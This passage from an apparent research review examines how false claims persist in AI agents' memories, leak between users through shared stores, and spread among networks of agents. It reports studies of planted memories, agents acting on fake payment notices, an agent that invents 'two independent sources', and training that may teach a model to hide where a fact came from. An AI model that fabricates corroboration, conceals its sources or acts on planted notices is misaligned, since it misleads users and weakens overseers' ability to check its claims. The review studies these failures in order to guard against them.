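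Among runs of the same task, those that saved the claim failed 28.4 percentage points more often than those that did not, so differences between claims cannot explain the whole gap. Within the same combination of model and framework, the difference was 25.3 points, so the gap is not only due to some models being more likely to both accept and save false claims. But each combination attempted each task only once, so the data cannot compare the same model on the same task with and without a saved note. Part of the gap may still come from certain models being more likely to accept certain claims.

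The researchers came closer to an experiment when they strongly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save the claim. With Hermes-Agent, the share of runs in which the model saved the claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. With OpenClaw, the failure rate fell similarly, from 36.5% to 29.9%.

That fall is larger than the reduction in saving would predict. With Hermes-Agent, failure without a saved claim was 30.0%. Together with the overall rate of 35.3%, this implies a failure rate of about 53% when the model did save the claim, or 23 points more. Saving 8.6 percentage points fewer claims should then have lowered overall failure by

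0.086 × 23 ≈ 2 points

but it fell by 6. The instruction probably had other effects, such as making the model more wary of the claim or its remaining notes more cautious. Part of the discrepancy may also come from an automatic check that missed some saved notes. Without the instruction, annotators found notes that gave the claim more authority in 34.1% of runs, though the check had counted a saved claim in only 22.8%.

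A test of corrections offers better evidence that the note itself matters. The user spent two turns either retracting the claim in conversation or asking the agent to correct or delete its note. When the second chat stayed on the same subject, Hermes-Agent's failure rate was 36.3% with no correction, 33.6% after the retraction and 30.3% after the request to edit the note. Since the user disowned the claim in both conditions, the extra 3.3-point drop is hard to explain unless the stored text has an effect. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of editing, so most of the improvement can't have come from deletion. A correction written beside the claim may have been enough.

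Pulipaka and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selected notes by giving 18 models ready-made memories. The median failure rate was 97% on questions where a stored belief could bias the answer, and 53% on questions where memories from an unrelated part of the user's life could intrude. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers ran an automated search for the combinations of memories and questions most likely to cause failures. But they show that a model can rely heavily on a memory it did not write.

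### Facts that conflict with what the model knows

The effect of a false record may depend on whether the model has learned something that contradicts it. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) examined state that persists in agent software even without a deliberate memory feature. For example, a tool stays registered under its name until someone removes it, and a program can save its state in one session and load it in the next.

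Wang planted false facts, preferences, personas and instructions in 20 models from nine families. The models corrected false facts that contradicted their training, but the planted preferences, personas and instructions persisted at 100% over ten turns. The planted content had an effect only when a name tied it to something that came up later.

In a longer test of 20 turns on three of the models, GPT-4o-mini never adopted the planted false fact. Two small Qwen2.5-coder models did not use it at first, but later adopted it and still held it at turn 20, so not every model corrects false facts. A check immediately after the planting would have missed this, as it would in four of the twelve combinations of model and content that Wang tested.

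Each combination had only five runs. A behaviour with a true rate of 55% would appear in all five about one time in twenty, so "100%" may overstate how reliable these effects are. The figures also describe turns within an ongoing exchange, so they do not measure how often a fabrication persists across a user's separate conversations.

The model's training may contain nothing to prompt a correction when an article is invented, because no source states that Hallworth and Idris did not study evening light. The system could also save the invention as a preference, the form that persisted most reliably. If the saved note reads "The student prefers to cite Hallworth and Idris," nothing obvious in a later session would lead the model to check it.

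### Believing a false fact or playing along

A model that uses a false note may treat it as true, or may only be following the text it was given. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to distinguish between these two possibilities. They put false facts in a labelled field of the system prompt and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, questions that depended on them. The facts ranged from absurd claims, such as New York being the capital of Canada, to plausible ones with invented details involving named effects, dates or authors.

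In one test with 80 facts, the ordinary model went along with the false fact in 30% of its answers, but it did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8% of its answers. On tasks that required applying the fact, such as debugging code or estimating a quantity, it almost always identified the source when it used the fact.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates the intermediate stages of a model's computation into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model processed an answer. The ordinary model's count was much higher when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. Together with the model's habit of naming the source, this suggests that it was mostly playing along. However, the ordinary model often refused to act on the false fact, and in those cases the researchers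 measured its reaction to text that a specially trained version had written.

That version had been trained on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document in the same labelled field. When asked simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, a model trained on 10,000 facts acted on the false fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the ordinary model. The lens showed no sign that the trained model registered these facts as false. Further training that penalised mentioning the source made the model cite the prompt less, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught it to hide its source without changing what it treats as true.

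Consumer assistants may not have had this training. The result still matters for memory, because developers may want an assistant to use stored information about a user without saying so each time. Nobody has tested whether training a model to do this also makes it more likely to accept errors in its notes.

Naming the source helps only if the user can recognise the mistake. If the assistant writes "according to your notes, Hallworth and Idris found a two-day difference", the student may assume the article came from their own reading.

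### Checking a record before saving it

One response is to test each new record before it enters memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, have a model rate how strongly the available context supports the record, from 0 for contradicted to 1 for fully supported. The system asks K times and averages the scores:

p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The system saves the record only if its average rating, p, reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.76, so the system would save that record.

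To test the method, the researchers built LoCoMo-Contam from ten of the long LoCoMo conversations. They selected 50 facts and changed one detail in each to make a false version. For example, "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago." The system first read the whole conversation, and the researchers then put the 50 correct facts directly into its memory. They then presented both versions of each fact as new remarks and recorded which ones the system saved.

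Without the check, half of the saved test records were false by design. With it, 34.1% were false. The published rates correspond to 29 correct records and 15 false ones, so the check rejected 35 of the 50 falsehoods but also 21 of the 50 truths. Llama-3.3-70B did better as the checker, letting through 34 correct records and 8 false ones. Zhang and Li attribute the wrongly rejected truths to evidence that was implicit or scattered over many turns. That explanation seems incomplete, because memory already held a plain statement of every correct fact.

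In a synthetic test with short, unambiguous texts, 1.2% of the saved records were false. Zhang and Li treat this as the best achievable result and do not expect it in ordinary use.

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that checks new information against stored records for contradictions. When it finds one, it can update the old record, reject the new information or flag both for a person to review. The researchers inserted 50 factual conflicts into guidelines for treating high blood pressure, and the system detected 66% of them, compared with 14% for the next best system.

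Both tests give the checker correct information to compare against. Suppose instead that memory already contains the false claim "Hallworth and Idris (2017) found a two-day difference". If the assistant repeats the claim, it matches the stored record, and the check approves it again. If the student later says that the article does not exist, this correction contradicts memory and may get a low score, which would keep the falsehood from being corrected. Comparing a statement with stored records can reveal a change, but it cannot show which version is true.

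The first appearance of a fabrication is also difficult to catch. If the checker reads the conversation, it finds the assistant stating the claim, which looks like full support. If it consults only older records, it finds no support for the fabricated article, but the same is true of any new fact. A check for contradictions lets both through, since an article nobody has mentioned before conflicts with nothing. Zhang and Li acknowledge that consistency stands in for correctness and cannot replace checking against an authoritative source.

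Asking the model about the claim outside the conversation that contains it avoids some of this circularity. Wang found that this kind of check reduced contamination by 20% to 79%. But the check uses the same model weights, so a fabrication that the model produces consistently could pass again.

### Planted claims and the model's own inventions

The studies differ in where the falsehood came from and in how much of its path they followed.

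| Study | Source of the falsehood | What the researchers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | False details planted in the assistant's replies, and memory systems' own extraction errors | Saving, updating and later answers |
| Ha and colleagues | Memory systems' own errors | The stage at which each wrong answer began |
| Mao and colleagues | Claims from a scripted user | Saving and answers in a new session |
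| Pulipaka and colleagues | Ready-made memories | Answers with those memories in the prompt |
| Wang | Planted facts, preferences, personas and instructions | Persistence from turn to turn |
| Sutradhar and Roger | False facts that another model wrote | Answers and internal signals |
| Zhang and Li | True statements with one detail changed | Whether the system saved them |
| Zhao and colleagues | Conflicts inserted into medical guidelines | Whether the system detected them |

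Of the eight studies, only those by Chen and colleagues and by Ha and colleagues examine falsehoods that a model produced itself, and those are mostly mistakes in recording or using a conversation. None follows an answer that a model invented, such as a reference to a nonexistent article, into a saved record and then into a later session.

The results for planted claims could overstate how often an invention like the Hallworth and Idris article carries over. In PASB, agents saved a claim most often when they had agreed to remember or apply it, and an agent has less reason to save the article if the user never mentions it again. The results could also be too low, because an agent might challenge a user's dubious claim but has already presented its own invention as true.

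## Can it reach other users of the same system?

A fabrication in one person's session cannot affect another person's answers if the weights stay fixed and the system keeps each user's stored text separate. Any answer depends on three things:

y = f(θ, x, ε)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the whole prompt, including memory and retrieved text, and ε for the random choice of words. One student's conversation can change another student's answer only by changing θ or x. If it changes neither and both students still get Hallworth and Idris, the match is recurrence, even if it is exact.

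Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Attacker Needed* that organisations often use one agent for a whole team, and that the agent reuses text it stored from one member's work when it helps another.

### How one user's text enters another's session

Some teams share a memory bank. EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about hospital records, saves each question with the background knowledge and code it used to answer. When a similar question arrives, the agent retrieves the saved examples and adapts their code. If a department shares one bank, one doctor's question can bring up code that the agent wrote for another doctor.

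An assistant in a workplace chat tool may read the full history of its exchanges with everyone in the workspace. If it cited Hallworth and Idris to one colleague on Monday, that answer is still in the prompt when another colleague asks about ward lighting on Thursday. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes leaks between users partly to training, because most models learn from conversations with one person at a time and do not learn to track who may see what.

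An agent can also write to a group's knowledge base. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a shared "playbook". When another member asks about the group's work, the agent may summarise those methods. The risk described in the paper is that this could reveal unpublished research, but an invented measurement setting could reach the other member in the same way. That member would have less reason to question the setting because it would look like the group's established practice.

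With a semantic cache, the model may not run at all. The cache stores each answer with a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning, then returns that answer to anyone whose prompt is similar enough. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) warns that two customers with nearly identical questions can get the same stored answer, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. A student who asked about evening light could receive the first student's answer word for word, including the false reference to Hallworth and Idris. In the other arrangements, the model would run and might ignore or correct that reference.

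### Separate stores and permission checks

Keeping all users' records in one store can expose one user's records to another, even when nobody intends to share them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between synthetic users to searches that returned another user's entries. Any one of three measures could block these leaks: dividing the store by user, filtering records by owner, or checking ownership again before the retrieved text reaches the model.

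Lin and colleagues express the requirement as a rule for retrieval:

R(q, u, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : u ∈ scope(m)}

M is the memory, q is the question and u is the user. The rule allows the search R to return a record m only if u has permission to read it.

MemClaw, a memory service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), applies a similar rule. It finds records on the same topic, then removes those the requester is not allowed to see. Each record also identifies the agent that wrote it and links to any record that replaced it. The tianpan.co post argues that filtering after retrieval is not enough and recommends enforcing the separation in the database itself. The MemLeak results suggest that filtering after retrieval can work, but a filter in application code protects only the requests that pass through it.

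Knowing that a consumer assistant keeps personal notes about its user is not enough to tell whether a falsehood can reach other users. That depends on how the company stores those notes and whether it reuses other text, such as cached answers.

Permission checks also don't stop a falsehood from spreading through records that colleagues are meant to share, because they control who may read a record without checking whether it is true. If the student and a hospital colleague both have access to a department's reference file, the entry for Hallworth and Idris passes the check.

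Most memory benchmarks cannot detect falsehoods spreading between users, because they give each question, document or conversation its own store. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) found this in 12 of the 14 benchmarks it examined. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for systems with several users and agents, with a separate set of tests for what memory retains and leaks.

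### One user's instructions in another user's answer

Yang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary request from one user could spoil a later user's answer. They call this unintentional cross-user contamination, because neither user is trying to cause harm. The process has three operations:

S₁ = W(S₀, i)

c = R(S₁, q)

y = A(q, c)

The agent saves an earlier user's interaction to a shared state. When a later user asks a question, the agent retrieves relevant text from that state and uses it to answer. For comparison, the agent also handles the same question without the earlier interaction in the shared state. Contamination occurs when the agent succeeds without that interaction but fails with it.

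The researchers used EHRAgent with two databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, and a second agent in a simulated workspace on the chat service Slack. They wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired each with up to three later tasks that it could disrupt. They kept only tasks that the agent could complete without the earlier record, and ran each pair three times.

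One paper distinguishes three types of contamination. In one of them, semantic contamination, the system applies an earlier user's meaning of a term to a later user's request. For example, one user wants microbiology cultures counted as "lab tests" for a dashboard, and the next person who asks for the five most frequent lab tests gets a list that includes cultures.

Transformation contamination changes the form of the answer. One user wanted the number of a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". When a later user asked how many visits another patient had made, the agent answered "nonzero" instead of 1. In procedural contamination, the agent copies a method. On Slack, it skipped messages containing links when counting one user's results, then skipped them again when another user asked for a ranking based on all messages.

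The contamination rate was 59.6% on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. On eICU, nearly all the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user can at least recognize as a failure. About 35% of all MIMIC-III runs therefore gave a wrong answer, and 24% gave none.

### How "last year" changes its meaning

One eICU convention concerns the phrase "last year". A user asks how many patients were admitted "last year (past 12 months)". The agent writes code that counts back twelve months from the current date, then saves the question and the code. When another user later asks about "last year", meaning the previous calendar year, the agent retrieves the saved example and copies its date filter.

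To see the effect, suppose that both users ask for the number of admissions on 1 October 2026. The hospital admitted 40 patients a month in 2025 and has admitted 50 a month in 2026. The later user should get

12 × 40 = 480

but the copied code gives

3 × 40 + 9 × 50 = 570

The result is almost a fifth too high. The code runs without an error and 570 is a plausible number of admissions, so the later user has little reason to check it. The earlier user, who wanted the past twelve months, got the right answer from the same code.

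### Could random variation explain the failures?

Some of the failures may have been unrelated to the earlier record. The agent could have succeeded at a task by luck when the researchers selected it, then failed when it tried again. In the hospital tests, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one, so an unrelated mistake would also count as contamination.

The agent ran with randomness turned off, which should limit this problem but may not remove it. Suppose that the selected tasks would still fail 10% of the time without the earlier record. If h is the share of the remaining runs that the record spoils, the MIMIC-III result implies

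0.596 = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − h)

which gives h ≈ 0.55. Random failure at that rate would account for only a few points of the 59.6%.

A test of cleaned records provides a rough check on this assumption. When the researchers removed the earlier user's special instructions before saving the record, the failure rate from transformation conventions on eICU fell from 67% to 7%. The agent still had the extra record in its memory, so random variation and the mere presence of another example probably account for no more than about 7 points of the original 67%. The MIMIC-III results don't support the same conclusion, because the failure rate there stayed at 28% or more for every type of convention. MIMIC-III's more complicated database also made the agent's code more likely to crash.

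A better comparison would use several runs without the earlier record and several with a harmless record on the same topic. The hospital agent retrieved four examples from a bank, which held four before the earlier interaction and five after it. The new record therefore usually replaced one of the original examples among those retrieved, and that alone could have changed some answers.

### Cleaning records before saving them

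For the cleaning test, GPT-4o rewrote each interaction before it entered the shared state. Its instructions were to keep the general task, remove anything specific to the original user, and save nothing if it could not produce a safe version. On Slack, this reduced contamination from 57% to 6%. It worked less well in the hospital systems:

| Type of contamination | MIMIC-III, original records | MIMIC-III, cleaned records | eICU, original records | eICU, cleaned records |
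|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% | 28% | 89% | 63% |
| Transformation | 69% | 47% | 67% | 7% |
| Procedural | 44% | 41% | 64% | 50% |
| All | 60% | 41% | 71% | 33% |

The Slack agent's shared state consisted of conversation, so removing the instruction left nothing for the agent to copy. The hospital agent also saved code, which the cleaning step did not change. In the "last year" example, cleaning could delete the words "past 12 months" but leave the twelve-month filter in the code. The saved question would then look like an ordinary request about last year, but the code saved with it would answer a different question.

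How much this matters depends on how heavily the agent relies on the saved code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the questions required combining at least three of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent copied old solutions more often with MIMIC-III because writing new ones was harder. Procedural conventions are the hardest to clean because they can affect the structure of the whole program rather than a single line.

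Deleting a bad record later may also not be enough if the agent has already built on it. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything the agent had derived from them helped more, but did not fully restore performance.

Cleaning that removes personal instructions would probably do little to remove an invented reference. The invented article by Hallworth and Idris appears useful to anyone working on ward lighting, and it is not a preference or a formatting rule. A cleaning model that does not identify it as false could keep it as general knowledge.

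### From conventions to fabrications

The study by Yang and colleagues demonstrates a route between users, but its rates do not measure how often fabrications spread that way. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, an older model, and wrote the conventions by hand to cause errors that they could verify. They also made the earlier and later questions similar so that the agent would retrieve the relevant record. The agent retrieved four of the five records in the bank each time, so the relevant one had little chance of being left out.

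In ordinary use, a fabrication would have to pass through each stage:

P(reaches a later answer) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

The experiments made the probabilities of saving and retrieving a record close to 1, and mainly measured how often the model used it. Suppose a hospital system has a 50% chance of saving the reference to Hallworth and Idris, retrieves it for 10% of related questions, and uses it 60% of the time once retrieved. The chance that the reference affects any one later answer to a related question is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 3%.

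A small chance per question can still matter in a busy department. Once the system has saved the reference, each related question has a 6% chance of bringing it into the answer. If staff ask 50 such questions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one answer uses the reference is

0.5 × (1 − 0.94⁵⁰) ≈ 48%

The earlier users' records were also correct for the people who created them, so they were not fabrications. One convention came closer to a questionable factual claim, with a user saying they had been told that the recorded hospital costs could be about half the actual total. In some of the Slack dialogues, the agent itself supplied the rule. It told one user that the #general channel was only for official announcements, then posted a later user's survey in a smaller channel instead of the most populous one. This resembles an assistant's invention spreading to another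 user, although the researchers had designed the rule.

The closest example to a real fabrication was a programming mistake that the model made itself and that reached another user through shared memory. A user asked for the size of the change in a patient's respiration between the first and last readings. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Cleaning removed the request for the size of the change but kept the code. When a later user asked for the change, the agent reused the code and gave 26, the range of all the readings.

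### What newer models put in shared memory

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested how eight more recent models handle information in workplaces. They created 265 scenarios and labelled which users could legitimately know each fact. In one type of task, a hospital team uses information held by different staff members to decide whether to discharge a patient. The researchers examined the effects of memory in detail with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each user's agent had a private store and could also read from and write to a shared one.

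Memory helped the agents gather 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the information they needed, depending on how strongly the prompt emphasised privacy. It also exposed more restricted facts to the wrong users. The share exposed was 14.9% to 28.0% without memory and 35.6% to 50.0% with it.

These figures overstate the risk in a single run, because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as exposed if it leaked in any run. If the runs were independent, a fact with a 21% chance of leaking in each run would leak at least once in three runs about half the time. The researchers also counted a fact as exposed if it entered a store that the wrong user's agent could read, even if the agent never used it.

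The facts were true within their scenarios, so the study measures access to information, not the spread of falsehoods. Still, its results suggest that agents might be more likely to pass on falsehoods that look relevant to the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked as a single agent for everyone, it included only 0.2% of personal details that had no connection to the task, but 42.9% of details that looked relevant and should not have affected the decision. An invented study of evening light, for example, would look relevant to anyone planning a ward's lighting.

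### The benefits of shared experience

Keeping every user's memory separate would stop errors from spreading between users, but it would also prevent agents from reusing each other's good work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShareMem, a system in which agents contribute general procedures to a common pool but look up preferences only in their own user's memory. One employee's agent can learn how to complete a coding task from another's without adopting the other employee's naming style.

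Compared with agents that could use only their own user's experience, ShareMem increased the share of correct steps in web navigation by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points across four models. It also raised average success on tasks such as deliveries and travel by 1.25 to 2.46 points, and scores on a coding test by 0.16 to 2.91 points.

Sharing helped most when users had little relevant experience of their own. In one web navigation test, the gain from sharing was 4.10 points when a user's memory contained no experience of the website. It fell to 1.30 points when the memory covered about half of the cases, and disappeared when it covered nearly all of them.

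The quality of the shared material made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, the share of correct steps fell by 5.90 points with ShareMem and by 1.53 points with separate memories. If sharing began with its 4.10-point advantage from the main test, the larger fall would have erased it. The quality of shared examples mattered more because they were more applicable to the task, while the separate memories contained no experience of the relevant websites. The comparison therefore does not show that separate memories are better at resisting errors.

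In another version of the system, agents could see other users' preferences, which were clearly labelled as belonging to someone else and came with instructions not to apply them. A review of failed tasks found that agents sometimes applied the preferences anyway, so a label such as "from another user's session" may not be enough to stop an agent from using a false reference.

For the delivery and travel tasks, ShareMem learned only from attempts that the benchmark gave full marks. This kept many failed procedures out of the common pool, but it required a reliable way to grade results. A hospital assistant that recommends Hallworth and Idris usually gets no such grade, and a memory system could easily treat a colleague's thanks for the reference as a sign of success.

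## Do falsehoods spread from one AI agent to another?

AI agents often accept a planted claim when the pages they find support it, and some then repeat it to other agents. There is much less evidence about falsehoods that models invent themselves, because in most experiments the researchers supply the falsehood. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 540 planted claims through small groups of agents that could message each other, keep memories and publish pages for the others to find.

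### One round of the experiment

Each claim places an invented person or thing in a larger group, such as a nonexistent seventh member of the K-pop group IVE. The claims have four levels of plausibility. Highly plausible claims describe something ordinary, like the seventh IVE member. Moderately plausible claims require an unusual but feasible change, implausible ones depart sharply from what people expect, and impossible ones break a physical law, a definition or an institution's explicit rule.

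In the main experiment, six agents run on the same model. One of them, the promoter, has instructions to argue for the claim whatever the others say. The other five are "honest" only in the sense that nobody has told them to favour it. At the start, the simulated web holds real background pages that never mention the invented person or thing. The promoter acts alone in a preliminary round, sending a message and publishing an article. Ten rounds follow, each with four steps:

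1. Every agent searches the web with the claim as its query and sees the titles and excerpts of the top three results.
2. The agent reads these results, its neighbours' latest messages and its own memory. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain, and explains why in up to 30 words.
3. The agent rewrites its private memory, a note of up to 300 words that only it can read.
4. The promoter publishes another article. Each honest agent that accepted the claim publishes one too, and the others can find these articles from the next round.

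In the last step, write-back, the software requests an article whenever an honest agent accepts the claim, so the experiment does not test whether the agent would choose to publish one.

The acceptance rate in round t is

R(t) = (honest agents that accept the claim in round t) / (all honest agents)

If four of the five accept, the rate is 80%. Yu and colleagues average this rate over all claims. As a baseline, each model also judged every claim once without messages, web pages or memory.

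### How many agents accepted the claims

When asked directly, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, the acceptance rate was between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The table gives the results for six models, averaged over three arrangements: all agents connected, a branching tree, and two communities.

| Model | Accepted when asked directly | Acceptance rate after ten rounds | Claims that all five honest agents accepted |
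|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |

The values in the last two columns are similar, which means that the honest agents usually either all accepted a claim or all declined to. They had the same weights and searched the same web with the same query, so they could have reached the same answer without persuading each other. Agreement among five agents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five people who checked separately.

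The rates for direct questions are low partly because the researchers removed any claim that a small model, Qwen3-4B, accepted without evidence. A real fabrication would probably start from a higher baseline in a group like this one, because agents with the same weights as the model that produced it may find it plausible before anyone mentions it.

### Web pages, messages and memories

To find out how the claims spread, Yu and colleagues turned off different sources of information for agents running on Qwen3-8B. With web search alone, the acceptance rate was 85.0%, about the same as the 84.4% with all sources on. The rate was 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with memory alone, the latter close to the 4.1% for direct questions.

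Preventing honest agents from publishing lowered the rate only from 84.4% to 83.1%. For this model, then, the claim spread mostly from the promoter's pages directly to each reader, rather than through honest agents. In a separate test without any interaction, one false page among ten search results led to 88.1% acceptance.

Articles by honest agents may matter more for models that look for a second source. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent read about a nonexistent fitness tracker, the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. In the first round, it was uncertain because only one page mentioned the product. In the second round, its search returned three articles, one from the promoter and two from honest agents. The agent then accepted the claim and published a fourth article.

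A Claude Sonnet 5 agent changed its mind in a similar way about "Project Bindweed", a supposed drone research division at Amazon. It told the others that "two independent sources" confirmed the division, although both sources were articles by agents in the experiment. It then repeated this in its own article. Nobody had told the agent that the sources were independent, so it added a fabrication to the planted claim. These are single cases, and the researchers did not repeat the test of honest agents' publishing with either model.

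### After the promoter withdrew

In another test, the promoter sent no messages and published no articles from round 5 onward. Its old articles stayed online, and the honest agents kept their memories. For agents running on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the acceptance rate at each level of plausibility changed by at most 0.8 percentage points between rounds 5 and 10. The rate would have been at most 2.6 points higher if the promoter had continued.

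*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in groups that pool evidence to work out a fact. Honest agents could keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but left it uncertain rather than leading it to the true one.

The withdrawal result doesn't show that the belief survives in the agents' memory, because the promoter's articles remained after it left. Agents that run the same search every round would probably give the same answer even without a memory. Acceptance was low among agents with memory alone, but that doesn't settle the question, because those agents had never read the promoter's articles. To find out, researchers would have to delete the articles and keep the notes. The test also ran for only five further rounds and covered only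 two small models, both more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.5.

### Corrections

Yu and colleagues also tried to correct the claims after the promoter had withdrawn, again with Qwen3-8B. Publishing one refutation article per claim reduced the acceptance rate from 84.4% to 57.1%. Notifying every honest agent that the claim was false reduced it to 27.8%. Two general precautions, in place from the start, had much smaller effects. A reminder to judge independently lowered the rate to 79.7%, and labelling the original background pages as official sources lowered it to 83.4%. The labels could hardly have helped, since those pages did not mention the claim.

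The refutation article faced a lot of competition. By the end of round 5, the promoter had published five articles. If all five honest agents had accepted the claim from the first round, they would have added 25 more, so a single refutation could be up against

5 + 5 × 5 = 30

supporting articles for a place in the top three results. The broadcast avoided this problem by reaching every agent directly.

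The broadcast also told the agents not to treat the claim as established fact, so some may have followed that instruction without weighing the evidence. All 540 claims were false, so the experiment can't show whether agents would abandon a true claim just as quickly. After the broadcast, all five honest agents still accepted 10.9% of the claims.

### Whether accepting the claim was unreasonable

An agent with no knowledge of a product, and no evidence against it, may be right to accept a page that describes it. Companies release new fitness trackers all the time, and most pages about them are accurate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim is true after seeing a page that supports it:

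odds after = odds before × P(page appears if true) / P(page appears if false)

Suppose an agent gives an unfamiliar fitness tracker a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a page like this is 50 times as likely to appear when the product exists as when it doesn't, the odds become 50 to 9, or about 85%. On those assumptions, accepting the claim is sensible, even though it is false.

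If the second page merely repeats the first, it adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 85%. An agent that treats the second page as independent multiplies the odds by 50 again and gets 2,500 to 9, or more than 99%. The Claude Sonnet 5 agent made this kind of mistake. Its search results showed titles and excerpts but no authors, so it could not have known that the two articles were independent.

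A high acceptance rate therefore reflects both reasonable trust and poor handling of repeated evidence. Including true but unfamiliar claims in the test would help separate the two. An agent that accepted 95% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones would be telling them apart fairly well, while one that accepted 40% of both would not be telling them apart at all.

### What the model already knows

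*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that when Llama-3.1-8B was given a planted false fact that conflicted with its training, it had stopped using the fact by turn 10 in all ten runs. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the same model accepted 65% to 69% of the invented claims, perhaps because nothing in its training contradicted them. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, however, because Yu and colleagues' agents also found new supporting articles in every round.

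In one experiment, agents running on four Qwen models used their knowledge to resist some false claims, but they still accepted most of the claims that should have contradicted it. On average, they accepted 97.8% of highly plausible claims, 96.0% of moderately plausible ones, 83.9% of implausible ones and 82.4% of impossible ones. They also accepted 72.4% of mathematical claims, compared with 98.1% of commercial ones.

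Some of the impossible claims may have conflicted with that knowledge less than they seem to. One is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number and claimed that no larger prime exists. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, and a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent cited his proof when it rejected the claim. But another agent could accept that such a paper exists without accepting its conclusion.

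Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested the role of knowledge more directly. Their benchmark, MANBENCH, has 4,838 multiple-choice questions. A model first answers each question alone. It then joins a group in which the other agents argue for a selected wrong answer, and answers again. The researchers measured how often it abandoned a right answer:

shift rate = (questions right alone but wrong after the discussion) / (questions right alone)

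On general-knowledge questions, the models made mistakes only 9.4% of the time when alone. After a discussion with agents that all supported the wrong answer, they gave up 48.1% of their right answers. Knowing the answer therefore gives a model only partial protection when all the other agents disagree. As in Yu and colleagues' experiment, all the new evidence points the same way.

Many of these changes did not last. In a further test, each model summarised its conclusions from the discussion and later answered the question alone, with only that summary in its prompt. GPT-5's shift rate fell from 27.4% to 3.0%, but that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, fell only from 53.3% to 49.4%. A planted claim can therefore survive in a summary, depending on the model.

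Xu and colleagues report an even larger fall for GPT-5, from 31.0% to 1.7%, when the other agents had assigned roles, such as an expert who endorses the wrong answer. This result does not fit their other figures. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong alone, so losing 1.7% of its right answers could raise its error rate to at most

17.6% + 0.017 × 82.4% ≈ 19%

but they report 39.3%. Several other models show the same mismatch with this type of group, so the figures from the first type are safer to use.

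Training a model to resist false claims can make it reject true ones. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B only on examples of resisting the group, it changed 38.5% of its correct answers even when the other agents supported them. Adding training examples in which the group was right reduced this to 1.1%. When the group was wrong, the model trained on both kinds of examples changed its answer 21.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the original model.

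### Stated acceptance and action

A model can act on a claim even after rating it as untrustworthy. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices containing instructions to make a payment, disclose login details or follow changed arrangements. Each model first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. It then received a user's request to carry out the instructions, along with simulated tools.

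The models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. The user's request accounted for much of this. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the average rate for these notices fell from 67% to 27%. The models may have been following the user's request despite giving the notices low trust ratings, so these actions are not clear evidence of a false belief.

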